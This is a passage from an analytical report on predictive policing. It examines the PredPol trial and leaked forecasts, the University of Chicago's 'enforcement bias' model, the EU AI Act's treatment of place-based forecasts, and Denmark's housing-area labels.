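Three years later, two of the trial's authors conceded this. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) put the drop at 7.4% for the algorithm and 3.5% for the analysts, and wrote that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm's drop was larger. Official summaries are less careful. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant reduction compared with analyst patrols. The Center for Evidence-Based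 Crime Policy, in its *Micro Places*, rates the trial "very rigorous" and its result "effective".

Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, and three sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The ties to PredPol are a reason to want an independent trial, though they do not make the counts wrong.

### Arrests by race

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the algorithm changed whom police arrested. Across the three divisions, police made about 5,300 arrests on algorithm days and 5,500 on analyst days, after adjusting for the unequal number of algorithm and analyst days in North Hollywood. The racial make-up of those arrested was similar on both kinds of day.

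Inside the boxes, the number of arrests almost doubled.

| People arrested inside the boxes | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Latino | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| White | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |
| Total | 169 | 326 |

A test that allowed for differences between the divisions found no significant change in the racial proportions of arrests (p = 0.40), but the samples were small. In Southwest, where most of these arrests took place, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. Those figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17 under the algorithm.

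The racial proportions of arrests can also stay the same while the burden of policing shifts to different people. Arrests across the divisions didn't increase, so the algorithm seems to have concentrated them in the blocks it flagged. People in those blocks saw about twice as many arrests as people in the blocks analysts flagged, whatever their race.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the higher level of crime in the algorithm's boxes. When they divided arrests by reported crimes, the ratio was about the same in North Hollywood and Southwest and lower for the algorithm in Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%). The crime counts are puzzling, though, because the calculation uses 714 crimes in the algorithm's Foothill boxes alone, while the whole of Foothill had only around 630 on algorithm days. That estimate comes from the 346 target crimes reported on those days, which made up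 about 55% of reported crime. The 714 crimes probably cover a longer period than the days when the boxes were in use. If so, the count describes how much crime those places usually have, and the ratio is not the share of crimes during the trial that led to an arrest.

The study could detect a difference between two ways of choosing hot spots, but not a bias that both shared, because officers had a map of 20 boxes every day and there were no days without a map for comparison. If 50% of the people arrested would be Black without a map, and either map raised this to 70%, the study would show no difference between the maps.

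The trial also could not detect a feedback loop, because algorithm and analyst days alternated at random and drew on the same records. A crime that an officer discovered on Monday in a box chosen by the algorithm could influence both maps on Tuesday. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* also notes that the trial did not examine long-term use.

Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops and searches. Only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public end in arrest, but they still think it improbable that stops increased without more arrests. They limit their reassurance to forecasts based on reported property crime, and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if police use the method for arrests or for offences that depend on officers' discretion.

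### When officers misclassify crimes

The trial used the police records as they were. Brantingham's simulation of misclassified records, mentioned in the section on Oakland and Baltimore, randomly removed crimes (downgrading) or added them (upgrading) in an invented series of 620. Downgrading steadily lowered the background rate, but at levels up to about 20%, the change was mostly no larger than the differences between repeated runs with perfect records. Brantingham sees greater cause for concern when upgrading exceeds 5%, and the next level tested was 10%.

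A smaller bias can still move patrols. Suppose two squares are candidates for the twentieth box, with background rates of 0.050 and 0.045 and no recent crimes. If officers downgrade 15% of the offences in the first square, its rate falls to 0.0425 and the second square gets the box. Chance variation could favour either square, but consistent downgrading always counts against the same one. Brantingham acknowledges that squares near the cut-off are the most sensitive, and that removing crimes at random is unrealistic. In Washington, for example, officers downgraded different offences in different districts.

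Brantingham also argues that prejudice can distort the records in two directions. An officer who takes a Black victim less seriously may downgrade the crime, which leads to too little policing. Prejudice against a suspect may instead lead an officer to upgrade the crime, which results in too much. Brantingham expects downgrading to be more common because police learn of most crimes from victims. The evidence from Washington's 7th District fits this expectation, but the reasoning doesn't apply to offences such as drug possession, which seldom have a victim who calls the police.

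### The leaked predictions

A link on the Los Angeles police's website led to an unprotected server that held PredPol's forecasts for dozens of police departments. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation with the news site Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million of these forecasts, covering 38 US police and sheriff's departments between February 2018 and January 2021.

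The journalists matched each prediction to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. In each jurisdiction, they then compared the 5% of block groups that had the most predictions to the jurisdiction as a whole.

| Residents | Jurisdictions where their share was higher in the most-targeted areas |
|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 38 |
| Latino | 21 of 38 |
| White | 8 of 38 |
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 of 38 |

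If predictions had nothing to do with race or income, each number would be about 19. The result is clearest for white residents and close to chance for Latino residents, although The Markup used the lowest estimates that the census margins of error allowed. Across all block groups, the number of predictions correlated weakly with each racial or ethnic group's share of residents. The median correlation was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents.

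In some cities, the number of predictions varied widely between areas. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for a low-income housing complex in an area with six times the city's average share of Black residents. It made 154 for a mostly white area four miles away.

Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, which could hide differences or create false ones. The journalists could look at single blocks in a smaller sample of 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since 2010. In about two-thirds of these block groups, predictions fell most often on blocks with higher concentrations of Black or Latino residents. About ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions were for sports fields and shopping-centre car parks in wealthier white areas, and the analysis counted them as falling on the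 people who lived nearby.

The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data incomplete and erroneous. Jacksonville, Texas, for example, had set up too many shifts and received duplicate predictions. The data also included forecasts from after departments had stopped using the software, but the journalists had already removed these. MacDonald's main reply was that areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The company also declined to adopt the fairness penalty that its founders had tested on Indianapolis data, because MacDonald thought it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

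The analysis can't refute that reply, because it compared predictions with who lived in an area, not with how much crime occurred there. Even a perfect forecast would place more boxes in poorer neighbourhoods if they had more crime. But the company's reply concerns reported crime, which can differ from the true rate. National surveys have found that white and higher-income victims report violence less often than others. If that held in these cities, PredPol would have placed too few boxes in white and wealthy areas.

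Not every department relied on victims' reports. PredPol advised its customers not to predict drug offences, but four did so anyway. One of them, Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions. The feedback loop that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland also involved predicting drug offences.

It is unclear whether the forecasts changed policing. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in predicted areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. The most-targeted areas did have more arrests per person than the rest of their jurisdictions. These patterns could mean that the software sent police back to places they already patrolled, or that officers ignored it. In Los Angeles, logs showed officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations.

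### Checking the forecasts in Plainfield

Plainfield was the only department that supplied enough data on officers' visits for the journalists to test accuracy. Its police had paid $20,500 for the first year but told The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) that they never used the forecasts to direct patrols. For an accuracy test this was an advantage, because patrols had little chance to deter the predicted crimes. (A former sergeant quoted on the company's website described training more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes, which a captain could not explain.)

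The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) began with 23,760 predictions that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made between 25 February and 18 December 2018. The journalists removed 129 that coincided with a police visit. They counted a prediction as correct if police recorded a crime of the right type in the predicted box during the shift, which lasted just over 11 hours. To allow for imprecise addresses, they enlarged the boxes from 500 to 600 feet on a side.

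| | Predictions | Reported crimes | Crimes that matched a prediction | Predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 (14%) | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 (7%) | 0.1% |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | 336 | 34 (10%) | under 0.5% |

The low percentages in the last column drew the headlines, but they reflect the number of predictions more than the algorithm's skill. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a city with roughly one crime a day of the predicted types. Even if each of the 139 robberies and assaults had matched one prediction, only 2.4% of the predictions would have been correct. By the same measure, the algorithm that beat the analyst in Los Angeles's Southwest Division was right about 1% of the time, with 46 crimes in about 4,680 boxes.

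A better measure is the one used for Indianapolis, the boxes' share of crimes divided by their share of the city's area. At any given time, the boxes for robbery and assault covered about 2% of Plainfield's roughly six square miles and contained 14% of those crimes, about seven times the share expected from random placement. The burglary boxes covered about 3.4% and contained 7% of burglaries, twice the share expected. The Markup's conclusion that the software was "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" is reasonable for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault, though the estimate is rough because there were only 20 matched crimes.

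Random placement is also an easy standard to beat, because crime is concentrated in a few places. In Seattle, half of reported incidents over 14 years took place on 4.5% of blocks. An officer who knows the town could probably beat random placement too. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of the department's officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. When the department raised this, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

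The Plainfield test is also limited because it covers one small city for less than ten months and relies on reported crime. Plainfield's records list only the most serious offence in an incident, so a burglary that ended in murder would not count as a burglary. A crime just outside a box counts as a failure even if a patrol in the box might have prevented it.

But even if the test was too strict, the low success rate matters to a police chief. An officer who spends 20 minutes in a robbery-and-assault box is there for only about 3% of the shift. At Plainfield's rate, about one visit in 6,000 would coincide with a matching crime, so patrols would have to prevent crime mainly by deterring people after the officer had left. People who live in the box would still see the officer on the other visits. The criminologist David Weisburd, who reviewed an early paper on the algorithm, told The Markup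 that predicting crimes where they don't occur is "a destructive issue", because sending police somewhere can have bad consequences.

### The end of PredPol and its successors

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020. Their chief, Michel Moore, cited budget pressure during the Covid pandemic. The previous year, an internal audit had found too little data to tell whether the software reduced crime. One difficulty was that the department had not continued any random comparison like the one in the trial.

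PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and put less emphasis on forecasts. In a 2022 sales presentation, it offered San Ramon, California, three levels of service. Only the most expensive included automated daily patrol guidance, and San Ramon chose the cheapest.

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to ResourceRouter, SoundThinking's own patrol software. SoundThinking said it did not buy Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but it had already bought another forecasting product, HunchLab, in 2018. HunchLab's creator said its developers had tried to avoid repeatedly sending police to the same places by evening out the number of predictions across neighbourhoods.

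Some cities have banned predictive policing, but place-based tools remain in use. The 2026 Baltimore study reports that the city's police use AI tools more than before. Another method, risk terrain modelling, relates crime to features of the landscape such as vacant buildings, bars or bus stops, and can suggest responses other than patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, it showed that many aggravated assaults took place around vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. If such a forecast is wrong, a park may go to a neighbourhood that needed it less than another, which is a milder harm than unnecessary street stops.

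### The case for and against forecasting

The main argument for place-based forecasting is that it could make a proven method cheaper or more precise. The R Street Institute describes hot-spot policing as having one of the strongest evidence bases in criminology, and forecasts can identify the hot spots. Analysts in the Los Angeles trial spent one and a half to two hours a day choosing boxes, and the analyst in Kent spent three to four. The algorithm chose boxes automatically and predicted more crimes. A department without a skilled analyst might benefit even if the forecasts were no better than a good hot-spot map.

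Evidence that forecasts themselves reduce crime is much weaker. R Street reports that a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop. In a randomised experiment in Philadelphia, property crime fell when marked cars patrolled predicted areas, but the other kinds of patrol made no meaningful difference. The reductions were probably too small to affect crime across a whole district.

Evidence on violence is even scarcer. In Philadelphia, the predicted areas had so few violent crimes that the results were hard to interpret, and some went in the wrong direction. Another controlled experiment sent patrols to predicted hot spots of serious violent crime. It reported a preventive effect and no excess arrests of racial minorities during the experiment.

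None of these trials shows that a complex forecast prevents more crime than a simple map of the past year's incidents. To test this, a department could randomly assign days or districts to the forecast, the simple map, or ordinary patrols with no map. It would need to record stops as well as arrests, and run the trial long enough to see whether patrol locations began to influence the forecasts. The ordinary patrols would also provide the comparison that the Los Angeles arrest study lacked.

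## Chicago: using forecasts to measure enforcement

A University of Chicago team has proposed using crime forecasts to examine the police, whereas PredPol's developers built theirs to tell police where to go. In *Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias*, Huang, Rotaru and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to records of crimes and arrests, raised the crime rate in the model, and compared how predicted arrests changed in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. They concluded that when crime rises, police resources shift from poor areas to wealthy ones.

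They call this unequal response "enforcement bias". The concern is that residents of poor areas get less help from the police after a crime, whereas the problem in Oakland was that patrols inflated an area's recorded crime.

### From crime logs to forecasts

Huang and colleagues divided Chicago into tiles about 1,000 feet (300 metres) across and kept the 2,205 tiles that had recorded crime on at least 5% of days. For each tile they built three streams of data from the city's public crime log. The streams show, for every day, whether police recorded:

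- a violent crime (homicide, assault or battery)
- a property crime (burglary, theft or car theft)
- an arrest for one of these crimes.

Each entry is a yes or a no, so a day with five assaults is recorded the same way as a day with one. Unlike a median label, a tile's entry doesn't depend on crime in other tiles. The study leaves out drug offences because police records of them may be biased.

The model looks for links between streams. For example, burglaries in one tile might help to predict assaults in another tile ten days later. For every pair of streams and every delay of up to 60 days, the program fits a small model of the link and calculates its strength:

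γ = 1 − (uncertainty about the second stream when the first is known ÷ uncertainty when it is not).

A γ of 0 means that the first stream doesn't help the prediction, and a γ of 1 means that it fully determines the prediction. Chicago's 6,615 streams have about 2.7 billion possible links, of which about 62 million reached the threshold of 0.01. The program then learns a weight for each remaining link and combines the links into a risk score for each tile about a week ahead.

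The University of Chicago's *Algorithm predicts crime a week in advance* put the model's accuracy at about 90%, and many news reports repeated the figure. It comes from a measure called AUC, which is the chance that the model gave a higher risk score to a random day with a recorded crime than to a random day without one in the same tile. Guessing would score 0.50.

| City | Days ahead | AUC, violent crime | AUC, property crime | Arrest data |
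|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 7 | 0.87 | 0.87 | yes |
| Atlanta | 6 | 0.88 | 0.90 | no |
| Detroit | 3 | 0.89 | 0.90 | no |
| Austin | 3 | 0.88 | 0.87 | no |
| Philadelphia | 3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | no |
| San Francisco | 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 | no |
| Los Angeles | 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | no |

These are good scores, although a prediction counts as correct if the crime happened a day earlier or later than predicted. In five of the cities, the model predicted crimes only three days ahead instead of a week.

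Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure here because police recorded violent crime on only 7.7% of days in the average tile. The model was 94% accurate for violent crime in Chicago, but always predicting no crime would be about 92% accurate. When the model predicted a violent crime, it was right 46% of the time. That is far above the rate in Plainfield, but the Chicago study left out quiet tiles and counted common offences such as battery.

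Huang and colleagues also tested the model on data from Portland, Oregon, which the US government had used for a forecasting contest in 2017. The model beat the best entry in 119 of 120 categories. But the contestants had to submit their forecasts before the crimes took place, while the Chicago team worked with results that were already public.

### Raising crime inside the model

The second half of the study uses the fitted model as a simulator:

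1. Run the model on the real records and note how many arrests it predicts in each tile a week later.
2. Raise the rate of violent or property crime in the input by up to 10%, and run the model again.
3. Calculate the change in predicted arrests in each tile.
4. Compare the changes with each neighbourhood's hardship index, which combines measures such as poverty, unemployment and income.

With 10% more crime, predicted arrests rose by 15–18% in some tiles, mostly in well-off neighbourhoods, and fell by about 36% in others, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. The pattern was similar each year from 2014 to 2017.

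Huang and colleagues argue that the police have limited resources and give priority to wealthy areas, so a rise in crime draws officers away from other areas. They reason that if the police treated all areas alike, arrests would rise most in poor areas, which have more crime. Their 2019 preprint, *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism*, had presented biased priorities only as "a possible explanation".

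They then looked for the same pattern in the real records. Crime in Chicago rises from February to the summer, by similar percentages in rich and poor areas. Relative to the city average, arrests per recorded crime rose in wealthy communities and fell in the others.

A second check used daily arrests. When arrests rose in a wealthy community, they tended to fall the next day in a poorer community next to it. But for each community, the researchers kept only the most negative correlation between its arrests and those of its poorer neighbours. A wealthy community usually has more neighbours poorer than itself, which gives it more chances of a strongly negative result. With a year of daily data, the lowest of five correlations between unrelated series would average about −0.06, while a single one would average zero. Some of the difference between rich and poor communities could therefore come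 from the method.

### Does the pattern show bias?

The simulated responses come from correlations in past data, not from an experiment in which crime rose by 10%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their links can't establish causes. Many of the links may also be coincidences. By a rough calculation, with three years of daily records, at least 1% of unrelated pairs could reach the threshold by chance, and the program kept only 2.3% of all pairs. Good forecasts on new data show that the links work in combination under normal conditions, but not that the model responds correctly when crime rises across the whole city at once.

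Averaged over the city, 10% more crime led to about 30% fewer predicted arrests. The size of this drop is a reason to doubt that officers moved from poor areas to wealthy ones, because most of the lost arrests should then have reappeared in the wealthy areas. If police normally make 20 arrests in the areas where arrests rise and 80 elsewhere, a 15% rise adds 3 arrests and a 36% fall removes 29. Ishanu Chattopadhyay, the study's senior author, told the University of Chicago that arrests in wealthy areas take more resources. But to explain these figures, each extra arrest there would have to use as much police time as nearly ten arrests elsewhere. The summer data could have shown whether total arrests actually fall when crime rises, but the paper reports only how each group's arrest rate changed relative to the city average.

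Predicted arrests can also fall because the model predicts less crime. Suppose a poor area normally has 100 crimes and 20 arrests a week, and after the simulated rise the model predicts 70 crimes and 14 arrests. Arrests have fallen by 30%, but police still make one arrest for every five crimes. This could happen because in some of the Chicago simulations, raising one type of crime lowered the other in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The summer comparison is better evidence than the simulation because it uses arrests per recorded crime, which avoids this problem.

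Arrests depend on evidence and witnesses as well as police effort, but a constant difference in evidence between areas can't explain the result. If police solve 30% of assaults in one area and 15% in another because more witnesses come forward in the first, a 10% rise in assaults should raise arrests by 10% in both. For evidence to explain the result, it would have to get worse in poor areas as crime rises, perhaps because the additional crimes are gang shootings that witnesses are afraid to discuss.

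The mix of crimes may also change in wealthy areas, which include the Loop and the Near North Side. These are Chicago's main business and shopping districts, and they draw many visitors in summer. Shoplifting counts as property crime in the study and is easy to solve when a store guard has already caught the thief. Comparing a single offence, such as home burglary, would be more convincing.

The police may be overstretched in poor areas without favouring wealthy ones. When crime rises, detectives in a quiet district can take on more cases, but those with full caseloads can't. Residents of the busy district would then get worse service even if no officers were moved. That would still be unfair, but the remedy would be more detectives rather than different priorities. The study couldn't distinguish these explanations because it had no data on where officers were or which calls they answered.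 The phone-location study of 21 cities found that officers spent more time in Black neighbourhoods, but this doesn't show how much effort they put into solving crimes there.

### Crime records in an audit of the police

The model learns about crime from police records, so a change in recording can look like a change in enforcement. Suppose an area has 100 batteries a month, and police record all of them and make 20 arrests. The next month there are 100 again, but busy officers record only 80 and make 18 arrests. The arrest rate appears to rise from 20% to 22.5%, although police made fewer arrests for the same number of batteries.

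Huang and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing crimes that residents are likely to report and counting only arrests for those crimes, but they don't claim to have solved it. *Watching the Watchers*, a post about the study on its publisher's website, acknowledges that heavy policing can make an area's crime rate look falsely high. Chattopadhyay told Wray (2022), in *Algorithm reignites debate on crime prediction*, that the algorithm "will not be able to tell" when this has happened.

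The results for the other seven cities depend even more on how police record crime, because those cities had no arrest data. After a simulated rise in crime of 5–10%, the model predicted fewer crimes a week later, especially in poorer areas. Huang and colleagues suggest that police had moved elsewhere and so recorded less crime. But they chose these offences because victims report most of them, in which case moving patrols should have little effect on the count. If patrols have a large effect, Chicago's crime data are less reliable than they assume. Their claim to have demonstrated the bias in eight cities is therefore too strong.

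In *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026) later examined how missing records affect forecasts in Chicago. They trained a different model on records from 2022 to 2024. They deleted between 25% and 100% of the records from selected communities and compared the resulting forecasts with recorded crime. They treated a false alarm as possible over-policing and a missed crime as possible under-policing, then divided these errors among ethnic groups according to each community's population. For example, a false alarm in a community of 50,000 people, 80% of them Black, would add 40,000 to the false-alarm total for Black residents.

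Deleting records from communities with a Black, Hispanic or white majority generally lowered that group's share of false alarms and raised its share of missed crimes. The largest shifts were for Black residents. Part of this result is arithmetic, because the groups' shares add up to 100% and a fall in one must raise the others' combined share. Jiang and colleagues stress that they measured errors in forecasts, not police behaviour, so they did not test whether arrests respond differently in rich and poor areas. The study does show that gaps in the records can make a forecast worse for one group in particular. They recommend checking which communities' records are missing before police use any such model.

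### Auditing police or directing patrols

Huang and colleagues want cities to use the model to check whether resources go where people need them and track whether reforms help. They warn against reading the results as a reason to increase enforcement in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, where residents may already feel "over-policed but under-protected". Jany (2022), in *Researchers use AI to predict crime, biased policing in major U.S. cities*, reports that the reforms the researchers hope for include sending people other than police officers to some calls.

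This warning is easy to ignore, because if rising crime draws police away from poor areas, the obvious remedy is to send more police there. Vincent Southerland, a law professor at New York University, told Wray that police departments would use the tool to decide where to deploy officers, which would add to the over-policing of communities of colour. The sociologist Papachristos (2022), in *The promises and perils of crime prediction*, accepts that the model is more accurate than earlier ones but warns that misusing such findings could do more harm than good.

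Chattopadhyay's answers have not been entirely consistent. According to the University of Chicago, he said that the model's accuracy doesn't mean police should use it to swarm neighbourhoods. In BBC Science Focus' *An algorithm can predict future crimes with 90% accuracy*, he said its main use should be to simulate policies, but he also called a week's warning of a homicide "very actionable" and mentioned sending officers as one possible response. (The published model can't give such a warning, because it combines homicides with assaults and batteries, which are far more common.) He told Wray in July 2022 that the first deployments might come within a year. No police department was using the algorithm by the time of Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*

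Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people from community organisations, universities and public bodies, mostly in the Chicago area, and found that the interviewees drew very different conclusions from the same evidence. One police officer wanted to use the tool to send more police to Black and Brown neighbourhoods. One of its developers didn't want it to guide patrols directly. A community organiser who had been through the criminal justice system said nobody should use it. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the officer's interest supports Southerland's prediction.

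The team's main safeguard is that anyone can download and inspect the code. Chattopadhyay told Jany that this lets the public check whether police are using the algorithm appropriately. But reading the code doesn't reveal what officers do with a forecast, and the developer whom Ziosi and Pruss interviewed pointed out that a company could build a closed product from the code. Repeating the analysis also takes a lot of computing. Fitting the Chicago model took about 200,000 core-hours, or about ten months on one of the 28-core processors that the team used.

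Officers can also use forecasts in ways the developers did not intend. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, told the National Academies that an officer might focus on an area because of past predictions, even when there is no current prediction for it. The criminologist Nancy La Vigne told a National Academies workshop that police would use data to allocate officers even without predictive algorithms, so the rules should cover what officers do when they arrive.

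A city could make misuse harder by separating the audit from the forecast. An audit needs only past records, and the city can report the results months later for whole neighbourhoods, which would make them of little use for planning the next day's patrols. The audit may not need a forecasting model either. An academic researcher told Ziosi and Pruss that nobody had to develop an algorithm to reach the study's conclusions. The study's most persuasive evidence, the summer comparison, requires only counts of crimes and arrests. Adding dispatch records to that comparison could show whether officers actually left poor areas when crime rose.

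## How law treats predictions and labels attached to places

To correct a crime forecast for their street, residents have to find out that it exists, dispute the data behind it and persuade someone with authority to change it. The law often makes this difficult, because most rules on crime prediction protect identifiable people and an area-level prediction doesn't identify anyone. Residents have had more success in Denmark, where the government publishes the labels it gives to areas and some tenants lose their homes because of them.

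### The European Union's ban and its limits

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, bans one kind of crime prediction. Article 5(1)(d) applies when all three of these conditions hold:

1. Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system assesses the risk that a person will commit a crime.
3. The assessment rests solely on profiling the person or on their personality traits and characteristics.

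Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances, behaviour or movements. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later the Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how it interprets the ban, but they do not bind the courts.

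Place-based forecasts are "in principle" outside the AI Act's ban because they don't assess a specific individual, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. One permitted example is a system that uses past crime rates to score parts of a city for burglary or knife crime, so that police can decide where to patrol. PredPol worked much like this. A model that predicts a median label for towns would also be outside the ban.

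The ban can apply to an area forecast when a system uses the area's score to profile a person. Suppose software rated a person's risk of offending from their age, their car and the fact that they live in Elford, the invented town that heavy patrols pushed above the median. That system would be person-based, and the ban would apply because the rating used nothing else. But police could use the same area score alongside solid evidence about a suspect. In the Commission's example, two people suspected of planning an armed robbery had taken part in online chats about buying weapons. Software may combine place-based forecasts with records of the suspects' cars to support the investigation. The additional evidence must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that police can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact.

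The ban covers assessments by software but not the conclusions that officers draw for themselves. If a map flags a block and an officer there decides that a passer-by looks suspicious, no AI system has assessed the passer-by. Defenders of this boundary can argue that a rule against suspecting people because of where they are belongs in police law, where it would also cover paper maps and hunches. The Commission stresses that such laws still apply. However, they concern what an officer does to a person, and they give residents no obvious way to complain that the forecast for their neighbourhood rests on bad data.

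### High-risk duties and their new dates

The AI Act allows "high-risk" systems but attaches duties to them, including risk management, human oversight and checks for bias in the training data. Five police uses are high-risk:

- estimating a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- estimating a person's risk of offending, where this does not rest solely on profiling, or assessing the traits or past criminal behaviour of people or groups
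- profiling people in order to detect, investigate or prosecute crimes.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the three uses that involve assessing people do not cover mapping areas. One example in the draft is a terrorism threat level for a district of government buildings, which applies to everyone there without singling anyone out. A separate page of Commission examples also excludes systems that give neighbourhoods "criminality scores", as long as they don't profile individuals.

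Neither the ban nor the high-risk duties therefore apply to place-based forecasts. Of those duties, checking for bias is the most important for the problems in police records. These rules do not require a company that sells a neighbourhood crime map to find out whether victims in one district report crimes half as often as victims in another.

A lawyer could argue that the residents of a neighbourhood are a group under the fourth use, which refers to "groups", especially if a forecast uses their criminal records and not just the locations of past crimes. The Commission's draft supports the opposite reading, since it says that group-level analysis without personal data is not profiling. The draft is not final. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

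The high-risk duties for police systems have also been delayed, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The ban on predicting individuals' crimes remains in force.

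The same amending law makes some audits easier. It extends permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to systems outside the high-risk category when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. Auditors can often test an area forecast with census totals, which need no such permission. But the change could help a police force check whom its officers stop inside flagged areas, although it does not require that check.

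These laws offer little to a resident of a flagged neighbourhood. The high-risk rules don't require police to tell residents about the score, although national laws on access to documents may help. Data protection law gives people rights over their personal data, but a district's score usually doesn't count as personal data. A resident whom police stop can challenge the stop, but winning would not necessarily change the forecast.

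### Denmark's list of housing areas

Denmark's public housing law labels an estate of at least 1,000 residents a "vulnerable housing area" if it meets two of four criteria. The employment and conviction criteria both use two-year averages (Rosenberg Khawaja, *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin*).

| Criterion | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| Residents aged 18–64 outside work and education | more than 40% |
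| Residents convicted under the criminal code or the weapons or drugs laws | at least three times the national average |
| Residents aged 30–59 with only basic schooling | more than 60% |
| Average income | less than 55% of the regional average |

The next step depends on ethnicity. If more than half of a vulnerable area's residents are "non-Western immigrants" or their descendants, the law calls it a "parallel society", formerly a "ghetto". After five years in a row as a parallel society, it becomes a "transformation area". *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* (López Zurita, 2026) explains that immigrants count as non-Western because of their country of birth, whatever their nationality. People born in Denmark count as descendants unless at least one parent is both a Danish citizen and born in Denmark. A child born in Denmark to two naturalised citizens can therefore count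 as non-Western.

In a transformation area, the landlord and the municipality must plan to cut the proportion of public family homes to 40% by 2030. They can sell homes, demolish them, convert them or build private housing nearby. Some tenants have lost their leases as a result. The law does not require these cuts on an estate that has the same unemployment and convictions but where 48% of residents are non-Western.

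Like a median label, the conviction criterion is relative, so whether an estate meets it can depend on changes elsewhere. Suppose 1.7% of an estate's residents have convictions and the national average is 0.6%, so the estate's rate is 2.8 times the average. If the average falls to 0.55% while the estate's rate stays at 1.7%, that rate becomes 3.1 times the average and the estate meets the criterion.

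The choice of cut-off matters, however. A median label marks about half of all areas as high-crime even if they are almost identical. With a cut-off of three times the average, no area has to qualify, and areas that together contain more than a third of the population could not all qualify, because their convictions alone would exceed the national total. Extra enforcement also affects the two labels differently. If police everywhere obtained convictions against another 0.2% of residents, the ranking of areas would stay the same, and so would the median labels. But an estate at 1.8%, exactly three times an average of 0.6%, would move to 2.0% against an average of 0.8%. That is only 2.5 times the average, so the estate would no longer qualify.

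The Danish formula also differs from the recorded crime rate because it counts residents with convictions, wherever they committed the offence, and leaves out visitors who commit crimes on the estate. A conviction requires police to identify a suspect and prosecutors to prove the case, so the figure depends on enforcement even more than recorded crime does. This dependence is greater for drug and weapons offences, which police often discover through searches.

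Two hypothetical estates have 1,500 residents each, and the cut-off is 1.8%, or 27 people. On each estate, 20 residents have convictions for offences that victims reported. Police search people often on the first estate and seldom on the second, which adds ten residents with drug or weapons convictions on the first and five on the second. The totals are 30 and 25, so only the heavily searched estate meets the criterion.

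Finally, the label describes the past two years and makes no forecast that anyone could later check. It can also apply to an estate with few convictions if the estate meets two of the other criteria.

### The case before the EU Court of Justice

Tenants in Slagelse challenged the ending of their leases, and residents of Mjølnerparken, a Copenhagen estate, challenged a minister's approval of its development plan (EU Law Analysis, 2026). The High Court of Eastern Denmark asked the EU Court of Justice whether "non-Western" was an ethnic criterion under the EU's Race Equality Directive, and if so, whether the law discriminated directly or indirectly.

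Denmark's defences depend on whether any discrimination is direct or indirect. Direct discrimination means treating people less favourably because of ethnic origin, and the directive leaves almost no room to justify it. Indirect discrimination means that a neutral rule puts people of some ethnic origins at a particular disadvantage. A government can justify such a rule if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

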